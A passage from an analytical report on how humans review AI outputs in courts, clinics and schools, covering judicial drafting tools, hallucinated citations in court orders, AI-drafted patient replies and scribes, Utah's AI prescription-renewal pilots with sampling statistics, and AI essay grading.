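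The contract would also let the court extend the tool to criminal cases. It covers motions to suppress evidence, which can decide what a jury hears, and motions for relief after conviction. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, called these his greatest concern because an error could send the wrong person to prison or free a guilty one. Two judges who attended a court luncheon said colleagues had raised the possibility of using the tool on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions tainted by racial bias. One feared that judges would anchor on the tool's output and "get stuck to that initial analysis". The court's executive officer and Shlomo Klapper, the company's founder, denied any such plan, though a spokesperson confirmed that the contract permits it.

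In Riverside, Klapper asked officials which motions caused "the most pain". For criminal cases, they suggested those with the largest paper records, including death penalty petitions. A model saves the most time on these motions because it can summarise thousands of pages, but a reviewer would also need the most time to find anything the summary left out.

### Shenzhen: 744 cases per judge

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court built its system in 2024. According to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, judges soon used it in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases. It helps with 85 procedures, from filing a case to preparing documents, and judges are responsible for reviewing and modifying what it generates.

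Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a Chinese court's use of a language model to write judicial opinions, which they consider arguably the first systematic use of this kind in the world. They found that the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment. They expect this pattern to last however good the models become, because judges will still be accountable for the outcome.

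Rodriguez and the American state judges recommend the same order, and it does protect a judge from anchoring on the model's conclusion. But Liu and Li suggest that it could amplify the judge's errors and biases. A judge who has to write out the reasons for a decision sometimes discovers that they don't hold up. A model asked to justify the decision will usually produce a fluent argument whether the decision is right or wrong, and the judge may come away more confident than before. Liu and Li's experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence, so the risk is plausible but not established.

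Newsgd describes a system in Shenzhen that identifies the key issues and analyses the parties' statements during the trial. Fu Luqi, a senior judge there, said it had flagged inconsistencies in a set of loan agreements, which prompted her to ask about them. This seems useful, but it means the model can influence what the judge thinks about before she has decided anything.

*AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports the court's figure of 744 cases per judge in 2025, up by 249 from 2024. A judge who worked 250 eight-hour days a year and spent every hour on cases would have about 2 hours 41 minutes per case, compared with 4 hours 2 minutes in 2024. In this time the judge has to read the file, hold any hearing, reach a decision, and check and revise the draft. Ten-hour days would raise the 2025 figure to 3 hours 22 minutes. Spending a quarter of an eight-hour day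 on meetings and administration would lower it to about two hours.

These are averages. An undisputed debt may need twenty minutes, while a construction dispute takes weeks, and judges also have assistants. Still, the drop of 81 minutes per case needs explaining. Newsgd reports the system cut document preparation from an hour to less than five minutes. If each case needs one such document, that accounts for about 55 of the 81 minutes. The other 26 would have to come from the system's other functions, longer hours, easier cases or less careful reading.

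This answer depends on the starting caseload, which may be wrong. Newsgd reports that Shenzhen has 1,173 judges and more than 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 per judge, whereas Zheng's figures imply 495 in 2024. The two counts may define a case or a judge differently. Starting from 600, the rise to 744 is only about 25%, and the time per case fell by some 40 minutes. Judges would then have slightly more time for everything other than preparing documents. The claim that judges became 50% more productive therefore depends heavily on the denominator. In the system's first full quarter, the courts concluded 31% more civil and commercial cases than a year earlier, but cases per judge rose by 48.5%. Both figures can be right only if the courts counted about 12% fewer judges.

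None of these figures measures whether the judgments were correct. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026) reports that 23 courts in 11 provinces already use the system, and that guidelines published in April 2026 forbid using AI to issue rulings or final decisions. A judge with three cases to finish each working day can comply with those guidelines just by pressing a button to approve a ruling.

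### Pakistan: an experiment with 1,559 judges

The evidence from Pakistan's courts is much better, because researchers chose at random which judges got the tool. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges that runs on OpenAI's older GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and gives the model the ten most relevant passages. The judge can read those passages by opening the answer's footnotes.

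The 1,559 judges who enrolled came from 118 district courts and make up about half of the country's trial judges. A quarter of judges were familiar with any language model beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned the enrolled judges to three groups. They put most in the first group, which received the full course, because the academy wanted as many judges as possible to have it.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
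| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | – | – |

The targeted course was six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments. It taught judges to check the model's answers against the sources and warned them about invented citations. Judges who took it used the tool far more than those who only received a password.

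In a district with the median share of judges given the tool and the targeted course in the first wave, about 20%, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Judges did not report working longer hours.

Mehmood and colleagues estimated this figure by comparing districts with many early-trained judges to districts with few, before and after the training. They could not compare the three groups directly because Pakistan publishes case counts by district, not by judge, and the available records end in December 2024, before the generic and control groups had begun their courses. Chance determined which volunteers trained first but not how many judges in each district volunteered, so districts with many volunteers may have been improving for other reasons. The researchers checked for this in several ways, including looking at earlier years and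 reshuffling the assignments a thousand times, and the result held.

The effect is still surprisingly large, and I trust its direction more than its size. If 20% of judges produced a 6.3% rise for the whole district, each of them must have resolved about 32% more cases, assuming that their colleagues' output did not change. The average judge decides 115 cases a month, so that is over 400 extra cases a year, or about eight a week. After 40 weeks these judges had sent the chatbot just over 200 prompts each, about five a week, which seems too few to free enough time for the extra cases. Perhaps judges reused a good template many times or picked up better working habits on the course, or perhaps some of the increase has nothing to do with JudgeGPT.

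In the chat logs, nearly 60% of judges' prompts asked for an explanation of the law, a procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and asked the model to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, judges asked the model to assess which decision was right, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input. Compared with generic training, the targeted course led judges to use the model more for polishing and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where it is most likely to invent answers.

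The logs record what judges asked for, but not how carefully they checked the replies. Before the experiment, judges spent an average of 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments. At 115 decisions a month, that is about 37 minutes per decision for research, drafting and checking. A judge can open a few footnotes in that time, but probably can't read the rulings they cite.

Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals to see whether faster decisions were worse. There were 19.35 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases on average, and the rate fell by less than 1% of that average in districts with more trained judges. The fall is too small and uncertain to count as an improvement, but there was no sign of a large increase in appeals from litigants who felt that a machine had judged them.

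The appeal rate is weak evidence that the rulings were right. Fewer than 2% of resolved cases led to an appeal, so the rate gives no direct information about the other 98%. It would rise with the number of wrong rulings only if people appeal wrong rulings more often than right ones. Some surely do, but a litigant who can't afford a lawyer may never learn that the case cited against him doesn't exist. An appeal is also only a complaint. The more important figure is how often higher courts reverse the rulings, and the researchers expect to wait several years for useful data on that. They counted only appeals within the district courts, not those to the High Courts.

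The other check compared the writing in rulings that judges submitted from before and after the course. A language model, GPT-5-mini, assessed pairs of rulings by the same judge for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later ruling better about 59% of the time for judges with the tool and targeted training, against 42% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant in one of the tests. Two Pakistani lawyers, who did not know which ruling was which, agreed with the model on 70.6% of pairs, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%).

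The model is about as good a judge of legal writing as a lawyer reading the same two documents. But neither can tell from the documents alone whether a witness said what the ruling reports. A well-organised ruling with an invented precedent could easily be rated above a clumsy one with real precedents, and the model may also favour prose like its own. The rulings also came from coursework, so judges had some choice over what the researchers saw. Rulings by judges with the tool contained roughly three fewer references to statutes and precedents than the control average of about seven. The estimate is very imprecise for each of the two groups with access, though a joint test of both suggests that the tool had some effect.

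Lawyers could take a sample of a few hundred rulings, look up each citation and compare each factual claim with the case file. This would give better evidence of correctness than either measure. The work would be slow, but very little of it would need to wait for the High Courts.

### Two federal orders that skipped review

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors, and both later explained to the Senate what had happened.

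Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order on July 20 that stopped the state from enforcing a ban on diversity programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) later wrote in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information on the docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but this one was an early draft that went onto the docket without that review. In the letter, he doesn't say who posted it or whether he had read it.

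The state's lawyers found the errors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order misquoted the state law, named parties who weren't in the case and referred to four people who didn't appear in it. The order, which nobody had properly checked, had suspended a state law for three days when Wingate replaced it on July 23. He removed the original from public view and at first described the mistakes as "clerical".

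Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and his staff must print and attach each cited case. Printing the cases would catch an invented precedent but would not have caught most of the errors on the committee's list, which concerned the parties, the facts and the wording of a statute. He is relying on the second clerk to catch errors of that kind.

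The other judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, refused on June 30 to dismiss an investor lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research without telling anyone. Neals wrote that this broke the law school's policy and his chambers' own, which he had communicated only verbally. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that he too said drafts normally pass through several layers of review, and that this was an early draft that should never have reached the docket.

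The losing side again found the errors. In an October 2025 letter, Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the committee, described what the company's lawyers had reported to Neals on July 22. The ruling attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, quoted passages that were not in the cited decisions and got the outcomes of earlier cases wrong. Neals withdrew the ruling the next day, just over three weeks after issuing it. He filed a corrected opinion in late August that again refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The errors may therefore not have changed the result, though Neals may have been reluctant to reverse a decision he had already made in public.

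Both judges say their rulings bypassed review, so the reviewers had no chance to catch the errors. This explanation is less embarrassing than the alternative, that someone read the drafts and missed them, and outsiders cannot check it. *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, predicts that some judges will add the necessary checks but that others, who delegate much of their work to clerks, will not.

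Even if the explanations are entirely accurate, they are not very reassuring. Two chambers had review procedures that looked sound, yet in both an unfinished draft could become a court order unchecked. That could have happened before language models too, but a model's first draft looks finished, so it is harder to recognise as a draft than a human clerk's, which usually has gaps and notes to check something later.

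### Orders that the lawyers wrote

A judge can also issue a ruling that cites invented cases even if no one at the court used a language model. In many American state courts, the judge asks the winning side's lawyer to write a proposed order and then signs it. If the lawyer's research contains invented cases, they can end up in the ruling unchecked.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Court of Appeals of Georgia case, a wife had asked the trial court to reopen her divorce case after it granted the divorce, arguing that she had not been properly notified. Her husband's lawyer opposed this with citations to cases that did not exist. *Georgia court confronts lawyers’ apparent use of AI* (Freed, 2025) points out that the trial court's order denying her request included two of those citations. The lawyer had apparently proposed that order, according to *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated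 Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), whose writer had never before seen a court point out that a judge had cited a nonexistent case.

The judge was supposed to review the order but signed it without catching the nonexistent cases, though looking up the two citations would have taken a few minutes. The problem came to light only when the wife appealed. The appeals court threw out the order because it relied on case law that did not exist, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalised the lawyer. It would presumably have objected just as strongly if the lawyer had made up the cases without a language model.

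This has kept happening in Georgia. NoticeRegistry's *Payne v. State* summarises the appeal of a person convicted of murder who had been refused a new trial. An assistant district attorney had used AI to draft briefs and a proposed order for the trial court without verifying the citations, several of which were fictitious or misattributed. The state's Supreme Court vacated the ruling. In June 2026, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, the Court of Appeals called it "regrettable" that a court had signed another order written by one side's lawyer, which contained hallucinated authorities. Berman (2026) remarks in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that this sequence of events is not new.

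Rules about how judges use AI would not have prevented any of these, because the judges may not have known that a model was involved. Requiring someone at the court to look up every authority in a proposed order would have prevented them, but busy courts ask lawyers to draft orders precisely to save that kind of work. One federal judge reported having between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at any one time, and told Jaitley and colleagues that invented cases in a brief would probably go unnoticed unless the opposing lawyers spotted them.

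In the two federal cases the opposing lawyers spotted the errors, and the Georgia divorce order was overturned only because the wife appealed. The Volokh Conspiracy advises litigants to check any ruling against them for hallucinations, which is cheaper than an appeal. This is good advice for a company with a law firm, but it doesn't help a defendant who never appeared, or someone without a lawyer who assumes that a judge's citations are real. Litigants who wait can also lose the right to object. Berman mentions a March 2026 decision in which a litigant had forfeited the right to complain that the court relied on fictional cases. The known failures therefore come mostly from disputes in which someone was able to check the ruling, and there may be undetected failures in cases where nobody was.

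## Hospitals and clinics: which outputs reach patients, and after what review

Hospitals and clinics depend on their own review more than courts do, because patients rarely have an expert of their own who might catch an error. When a ruling cites an invented case, the losing side often has a lawyer who may notice. Patients see the clinic's reply but not the record extract the model used, and most could not tell that a dose was wrong for them.

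The amount of review depends on the task. A clinician must press a button to send a drafted message and must approve a note before it enters the record. When a doctor uses a language model to look up a diagnosis, there is usually no record of whether she checked the answer. Utah has agreed that software may eventually prescribe some drugs, with doctors reviewing only a sample of the prescriptions afterwards.

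### Replies to patients' messages

Nearly 90% of American health systems have a portal, a website or app through which patients can write to their clinic. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which covers 23 studies, reports that the pandemic raised the number of messages to about two and a half times its earlier level and that it has stayed there. Hospitals hope that language models can take over some of the work of writing replies.

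The draft appears in the clinician's inbox along with the patient's message. At one New York health system, the clinician can start from the draft and change any of it before sending, start from a blank page, or ignore both options and use the ordinary reply window. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that most live trials have run inside Epic's record software, with OpenAI's GPT-4 writing the drafts.

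In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) used the New York system's audit logs, which automatically record who did what and when, to track how often 75 professionals used these drafts from October 2023 to August 2024. The study covered more than 55,000 messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The professionals started from the draft 19.4% of the time. Better instructions to the model raised the figure from 12% to 20%.

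The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If the 19.4% use rate is a share of answered messages, clinicians used only about four of every hundred drafts and had to read or scroll past the rest. This reading seems more likely, because if the rate were a share of all drafts, nearly every reply would have started from one, and the researchers would probably not have called use low.

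People who turn down four out of five drafts are not approving everything in the queue, which is mildly reassuring, but they may be rejecting drafts without checking them for accuracy. Mandal and colleagues found that clinicians preferred short, informative drafts, and that physicians and support staff liked different tones. A physician may discard a draft for being long-winded without noticing that it is wrong, or keep a concise one that contains an error. The logs don't record how many of the drafts clinicians used contained errors.

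Low use of the model's drafts limits the damage a bad model can do, because clinicians still write most replies themselves. This protection will shrink as the drafts improve and clinicians use more of them.

Clinicians also edit most of the drafts they use. In one live trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians used 17.5% of drafts, but only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all drafts, about one in seven of the drafts they used went out nearly unchanged. In another trial, physicians kept the model's pleasantries and rewrote the substance. These edits suggest that many physicians read the drafts carefully, though they can edit a draft and still miss the important error, as in the ibuprofen example.

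### What the Dartmouth study measured

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a study from Dartmouth, suggests that heavy editing may have a cause other than mistakes in the drafts. The researchers collected about 146,000 conversations in which a clinician at a rural American health system had answered a patient. They trained small language models on about 144,000 of them and took their test cases from the rest. The hospital network did not allow the models on live messages, so no patient received a draft, and the researchers estimated how much clinicians would edit the drafts rather than observing them do it at work.

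Researchers estimated how much editing the drafts would need by comparing each one with a clinician's own reply to the same message. Software matched the two sentence by sentence and calculated how much of the draft the clinician would have deleted and how much they would have added. The best commercial model tested was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt describing what good replies contain. On 100 partly synthetic messages, clinicians would have kept about 20% of its text, and it supplied about 43% of what they wanted to say. Together, these figures gave an estimated 26% reduction in editing.

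The researchers then treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, and the reduction was 24%. Clinicians would rewrite a colleague's reply about as heavily as the model's. Most of the estimated edits therefore can't be corrections of errors, unless clinicians' own replies are mostly wrong. A clinic that counts edits to see how many errors its reviewers catch will mainly count differences in style and judgment.

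More worryingly, the study found that drafts from three small models without special instructions included questions about symptoms in only 2% of cases and about medication in 5%, compared with 36% and 30% for clinicians' replies. The drafts included a medical assessment in 89% of cases, compared with 34% for the clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote in about constant nausea. The model's draft said she might need to change her diet because of the drug, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

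The draft about diet leaves out a question but says nothing false, so a reviewer would have to notice the omission in a reply that already looks finished. Automation bias leads to errors of omission in such cases. A prompt that described the elements of a good reply raised the share of drafts that asked about symptoms from 2% to 26%. Newer models may also ask more questions than the ones in this study.

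Some drafts also contain outright errors. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts would have risked severe harm or death if a doctor had sent them unedited. In a separate simulation, doctors did send faulty drafts.

Careful review may leave little reason to use the drafts. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, guesses that a draft helps physicians substantially only if they edit less than 30% of it. If they edit 75%, he says, they may spend longer than they would writing the message themselves. The study's best drafts would still leave about three-quarters of the editing to do.

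Timing data from live use support the same conclusion. The New York clinicians took a median of 331 seconds when they used a draft and 355 when they wrote from scratch, though they may have chosen drafts for the easier messages. At UC San Diego Health, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024) covered 122 physicians, 52 of whom had access to drafts, according to Hu and colleagues. Those with access spent longer reading messages, wrote longer replies and saved no time replying. Clinics that buy the software to save time may save much only if clinicians check the drafts less.

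### Notes from recorded consultations

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. A speech recogniser, which is not a language model, first turns the recording into a transcript that shows who said what. A language model then condenses the transcript into a note, sometimes also drawing on the patient's existing record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, then often copies and pastes it into the record.

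O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed 57 studies of AI scribes published through 2025. Some clinicians use a scribe far more than others. Only three of the studies concerned dentistry, where the reviewers suspect that scribes are being adopted faster than they are being evaluated.

Both the speech recogniser and the language model introduce errors. In a test on dictated orthodontic records, one recogniser transcribed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day as a minimum of ten minutes. Recognisers also tend to drop or garble sounds like "mm-hm", which may be the patient's only answer to a question, and the language model can't recover an answer that is missing from the transcript.

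O'Kane and colleagues report that models invented 1.47% of the sentences in their notes and left out clinically relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Reviewers judged that 44% of the invented sentences and 16.7% of the omissions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

These small percentages add up over many consultations. Suppose a clinician sees 100 patients, and each consultation produces a transcript of 100 sentences and a note of 30. Her notes would contain about 44 made-up sentences, of which 19 could matter. They would also leave out something from about 345 transcript sentences, and about 58 of those omissions could matter. These totals are only a rough guide, because the lengths are invented and most of the evidence on accuracy comes from simulations and single hospitals. They suggest that a reviewer should worry more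 about omissions than about made-up sentences.

Clinicians' own notes are an imperfect standard. In one nursing study, half of the patient problems discussed aloud were missing from the record. In direct comparisons with clinicians' notes, the models' notes left out less but contained more invented information.

The clinician who reviews a note was at the appointment, so unlike the nurse with the ibuprofen reply, she can compare the draft with her own memory instead of relying on what the software shows her. That memory fades with time, though, and a doctor who signs twenty notes at six in the evening may struggle to remember what the third patient said about chest pain.

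In simulations, clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. A trial comparing two commercial scribes with usual care found only modest changes in the time doctors spent on notes, and only one product did better than usual care. Less rigorous studies, mostly without control groups, generally report larger time savings and less burnout. Several also found that notes got longer while clinicians typed a smaller share of them, so the signer has more text to check and has thought through less of it herself.

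O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the notes came from speech recognition, whose mistakes are often odd words in the middle of a sentence, so a reader may notice them. A language model's mistakes usually read smoothly, so there is little reason to expect reviewers to catch as many.

It is also hard to say when a note takes effect, because it may not affect the patient until another clinician relies on it months later. That delay leaves time for someone to correct the note, but an error that stays in the record can spread. If a scribe leaves a kidney problem out of a note, the software that drafts replies to the patient may later work from an extract of that note, and the nurse who reviews the draft will find nothing in the extract to contradict it.

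By then it may be impossible to check the note against what people said. Products differ in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, and O'Kane and colleagues say automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it also removes the only complete evidence an auditor could use to check the note.

### Answers that doctors look up themselves

Doctors can also ask a language model clinical questions directly. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the state's medical board, lists OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions during care, among the tools that already bring benefits when used well.

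When a doctor consults a language model, the model sends nothing to the patient. The doctor reads the answer, decides on treatment and writes the prescription, so formally a human has made the whole decision. The patient's record will normally contain the prescription but not her question, the model's answer, or whether she opened the studies it cited. If she followed a wrong answer, the error will therefore look like her own.

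This makes the use very hard to study from inside a hospital. Researchers can compare a drafted message with the final version and see how long the clinician took, but a look-up on a doctor's phone leaves no draft or approval in the hospital's system. The researchers behind Pakistan's JudgeGPT could read judges' questions because they ran the tool themselves. A hospital could similarly offer one approved tool inside its record system, but it still wouldn't see what doctors asked elsewhere. Most of what researchers know about how doctors handle wrong answers therefore comes from experiments, including trials with planted errors.

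### Utah's prescribing pilots

State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah has waived its own requirements for a few companies, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The waivers come from a programme that lets the state suspend particular rules while a company tests a product and reports the results.

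The best-known pilot began in January 2026 with the company Doctronic. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient confirms that she lives in Utah, picks her medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4. The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or supply controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

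A company called Legion has a similar agreement for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. In October 2026 the state added three more pilots, for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than the renewals because the software issues new prescriptions, though only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports a starting price of $4.99 a month.

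All three companies start with a doctor reviewing every case and loosen the review in stages.

| Company | Task | Doctor reviews before the prescription goes out | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctronic | Renewing about 190 common medicines | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 in each group | Random samples |
| Legion | Renewing psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random samples |
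| Nolla Health | New prescriptions for acne | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

Accounts of Doctronic's middle stage differ. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said a clinician would have to review prescriptions soon after the software issued them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, a doctor who reviews only 100 will see one of the errors on average, and may well see none.

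In a letter of April 20, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused, saying that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

The Doctronic pilot still had a human in the loop in August, seven months after its launch, although people often describe it as AI prescribing on its own. It moved slowly because each group of medicines needed 250 requests to advance to the next stage. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, according to state data cited by Nonalgorithmic. Split evenly over ten groups, that would have been about 232 each.

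### What Doctronic's results show

Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral overcautious in 31% of those cases.

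The company prefers a figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one approved. This method favors the software because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with it, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If another physician had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have agreed with the software only about 83% of the time.

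The state's slides report that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, so much of the 9% may be ordinary professional disagreement. But even 97% is below the 99% match with physicians' treatment plans that, according to Deseret News (2026), Doctronic advertised at the launch. It would also fall short of what the Utah Department of Commerce requires of Legion, which is more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

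There are two further reasons for caution. The reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys, the software and the physician could agree and both be wrong, like the model and the nurse in the ibuprofen example. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which examined whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. Its later slides show that changes to the pilot included better record requirements and the removal of one drug from the list.

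The numbers are also small. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests, or about a quarter, far below the 72% it recommended for renewal in the first five months. The two figures may measure different things, since some patients presumably gave up partway or went to a physician instead.

### What a sample can detect

In the last stage of each pilot, doctors look only at a sample of prescriptions that patients have already received. Whether this is adequate depends on the size of the sample. If a share *p* of prescriptions is wrong and a doctor checks *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

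1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table uses an error rate of 1%. Its last column shows how high the true error rate could be, with 95% confidence, if the doctor finds no errors.

| Prescriptions checked | Chance that at least one is wrong, if 1% of all prescriptions are | True error rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 18% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.0% |
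| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Nolla's first 100 patients are a reasonable test for software that makes frequent errors, but not for software that makes few. Software that got 3% of prescriptions wrong would have a 95% chance of making at least one error among them, compared with 63% for software that got 1% wrong. The next 400 patients are a better test, since at a 1% error rate they should include about four errors, with less than a 2% chance of none. But the doctor reviews those prescriptions only after the patients have received them.

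The weekly samples are weaker. Suppose the software issues 400 acne prescriptions a week, 1% of them wrong, and a doctor checks 20. She will find one error every five weeks on average, and in that time about 20 patients will have received a wrong prescription. Pooling the results helps, because after 15 weeks she will have checked 300 prescriptions and will very probably have found an error. Finding one alerts the company to a problem but does nothing for most of the patients affected.

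Small samples are also slow to reveal a change in the error rate. If a software update tripled the rate to 3%, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors 54% of the time. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has warned of a related risk in Utah, where a vendor may be able to change its system substantially once people have accepted it, without the scrutiny it faced at the start. A company could reduce this risk by returning to full review after every major update.

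Rare but serious errors are the hardest to find. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients receives one. A doctor who then checks 20 prescriptions a week for a year still has a 35% chance of never seeing a dangerous one. This may be tolerable for acne creams, since a poor choice will usually cause nothing worse than a rash, but it would be much less so for the blood pressure and diabetes drugs on Doctronic's list.

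These figures assume that the doctor recognises every error she sees. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and she catches only 60% of the errors she sees, she needs to check about 500 prescriptions, not 300, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Sampling works better when the company chooses cases by risk, for example by checking the prescriptions of every patient who takes several other drugs and only a few of the rest.

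### How anyone would find out about harm

Utah has at least set up ways to report harm, through monthly reports that Doctronic and Legion must send the state and complaints from the public. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had also rated none of the disagreements between its software and its physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". These disagreements are the closest thing to recorded near misses, because the physician wanted more information before agreeing to a renewal that the software had recommended.

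An outside team that tried to make the software misbehave found weaknesses. The state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and would stop the software from dispensing controlled drugs.

Doctronic has said publicly that there were no adverse events, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if patients and doctors had reported every harm, 600 renewals with no reported harm would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 200. Some harms would also go unreported, because a patient who reacts badly to a renewed drug will probably go to her own doctor or an emergency department, where nobody may know that software was involved. And while physicians were approving every renewal, the absence of reported harm reflected their review as much as the software's decisions.

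Hospitals that use drafted messages and notes have an even less useful record of near misses. When a clinician deletes a dangerous sentence from a draft, the log records the same kind of edit as when she shortens a greeting. One of the live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed gave physicians thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but a thumbs-down could mean either a wrong dose or an irritating tone. A separate button for unsafe drafts would let clinicians report the errors they notice with one click, but it wouldn't capture the errors they miss and send.

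## Schools and universities: grades, feedback and tutoring

A student can notice a wrong output more easily than a patient can, because she knows what she wrote and can often read the marking criteria. But a student who expects to do badly may accept an unfairly low grade without question, and hardly anyone complains about a grade that is too high.

In 2024 about a third of teachers in the OECD's international survey used AI for work, mostly to plan lessons and to learn about the topics they teach. Only a quarter of those users, or about one teacher in twelve overall, assessed or marked students' work with it. That share was at least half in Türkiye, Viet Nam and South Africa, and 85% in Uzbekistan. The OECD thinks use has probably grown since. Teachers can catch flaws in an AI's lesson plan before or while they teach it, but an AI's grade can reach the student without a teacher checking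 it.

| Where | What produces the output | Who looks at it before the student does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice work in a Washington state pilot | Language model | Nobody, if the teacher lets students see comments at once |
| Graded work in the same pilot | Language model | The teacher |
| Marking pilots in British colleges and universities | Mostly language models | The marker, who may only skim |
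| Texas state tests | Scoring engine, not a language model | A human scorer for about 28% of written answers |
| Massachusetts state essays | Automated scoring system | A human scorer for about 10% of essays |
| A British maths tutoring trial | Language model | A tutor, for every message |
| Tutors that answer students directly | Language model | Nobody |

### How an essay becomes a score

Grading software typically sends a language model the assignment, the student's essay and a rubric, which lists the grading criteria and describes work at each level. It asks the model for a score and comments on each criterion. The model generates the score as text, just as it does the comments, so the score can contradict the comments or fall outside the scale unless the software checks for these errors.

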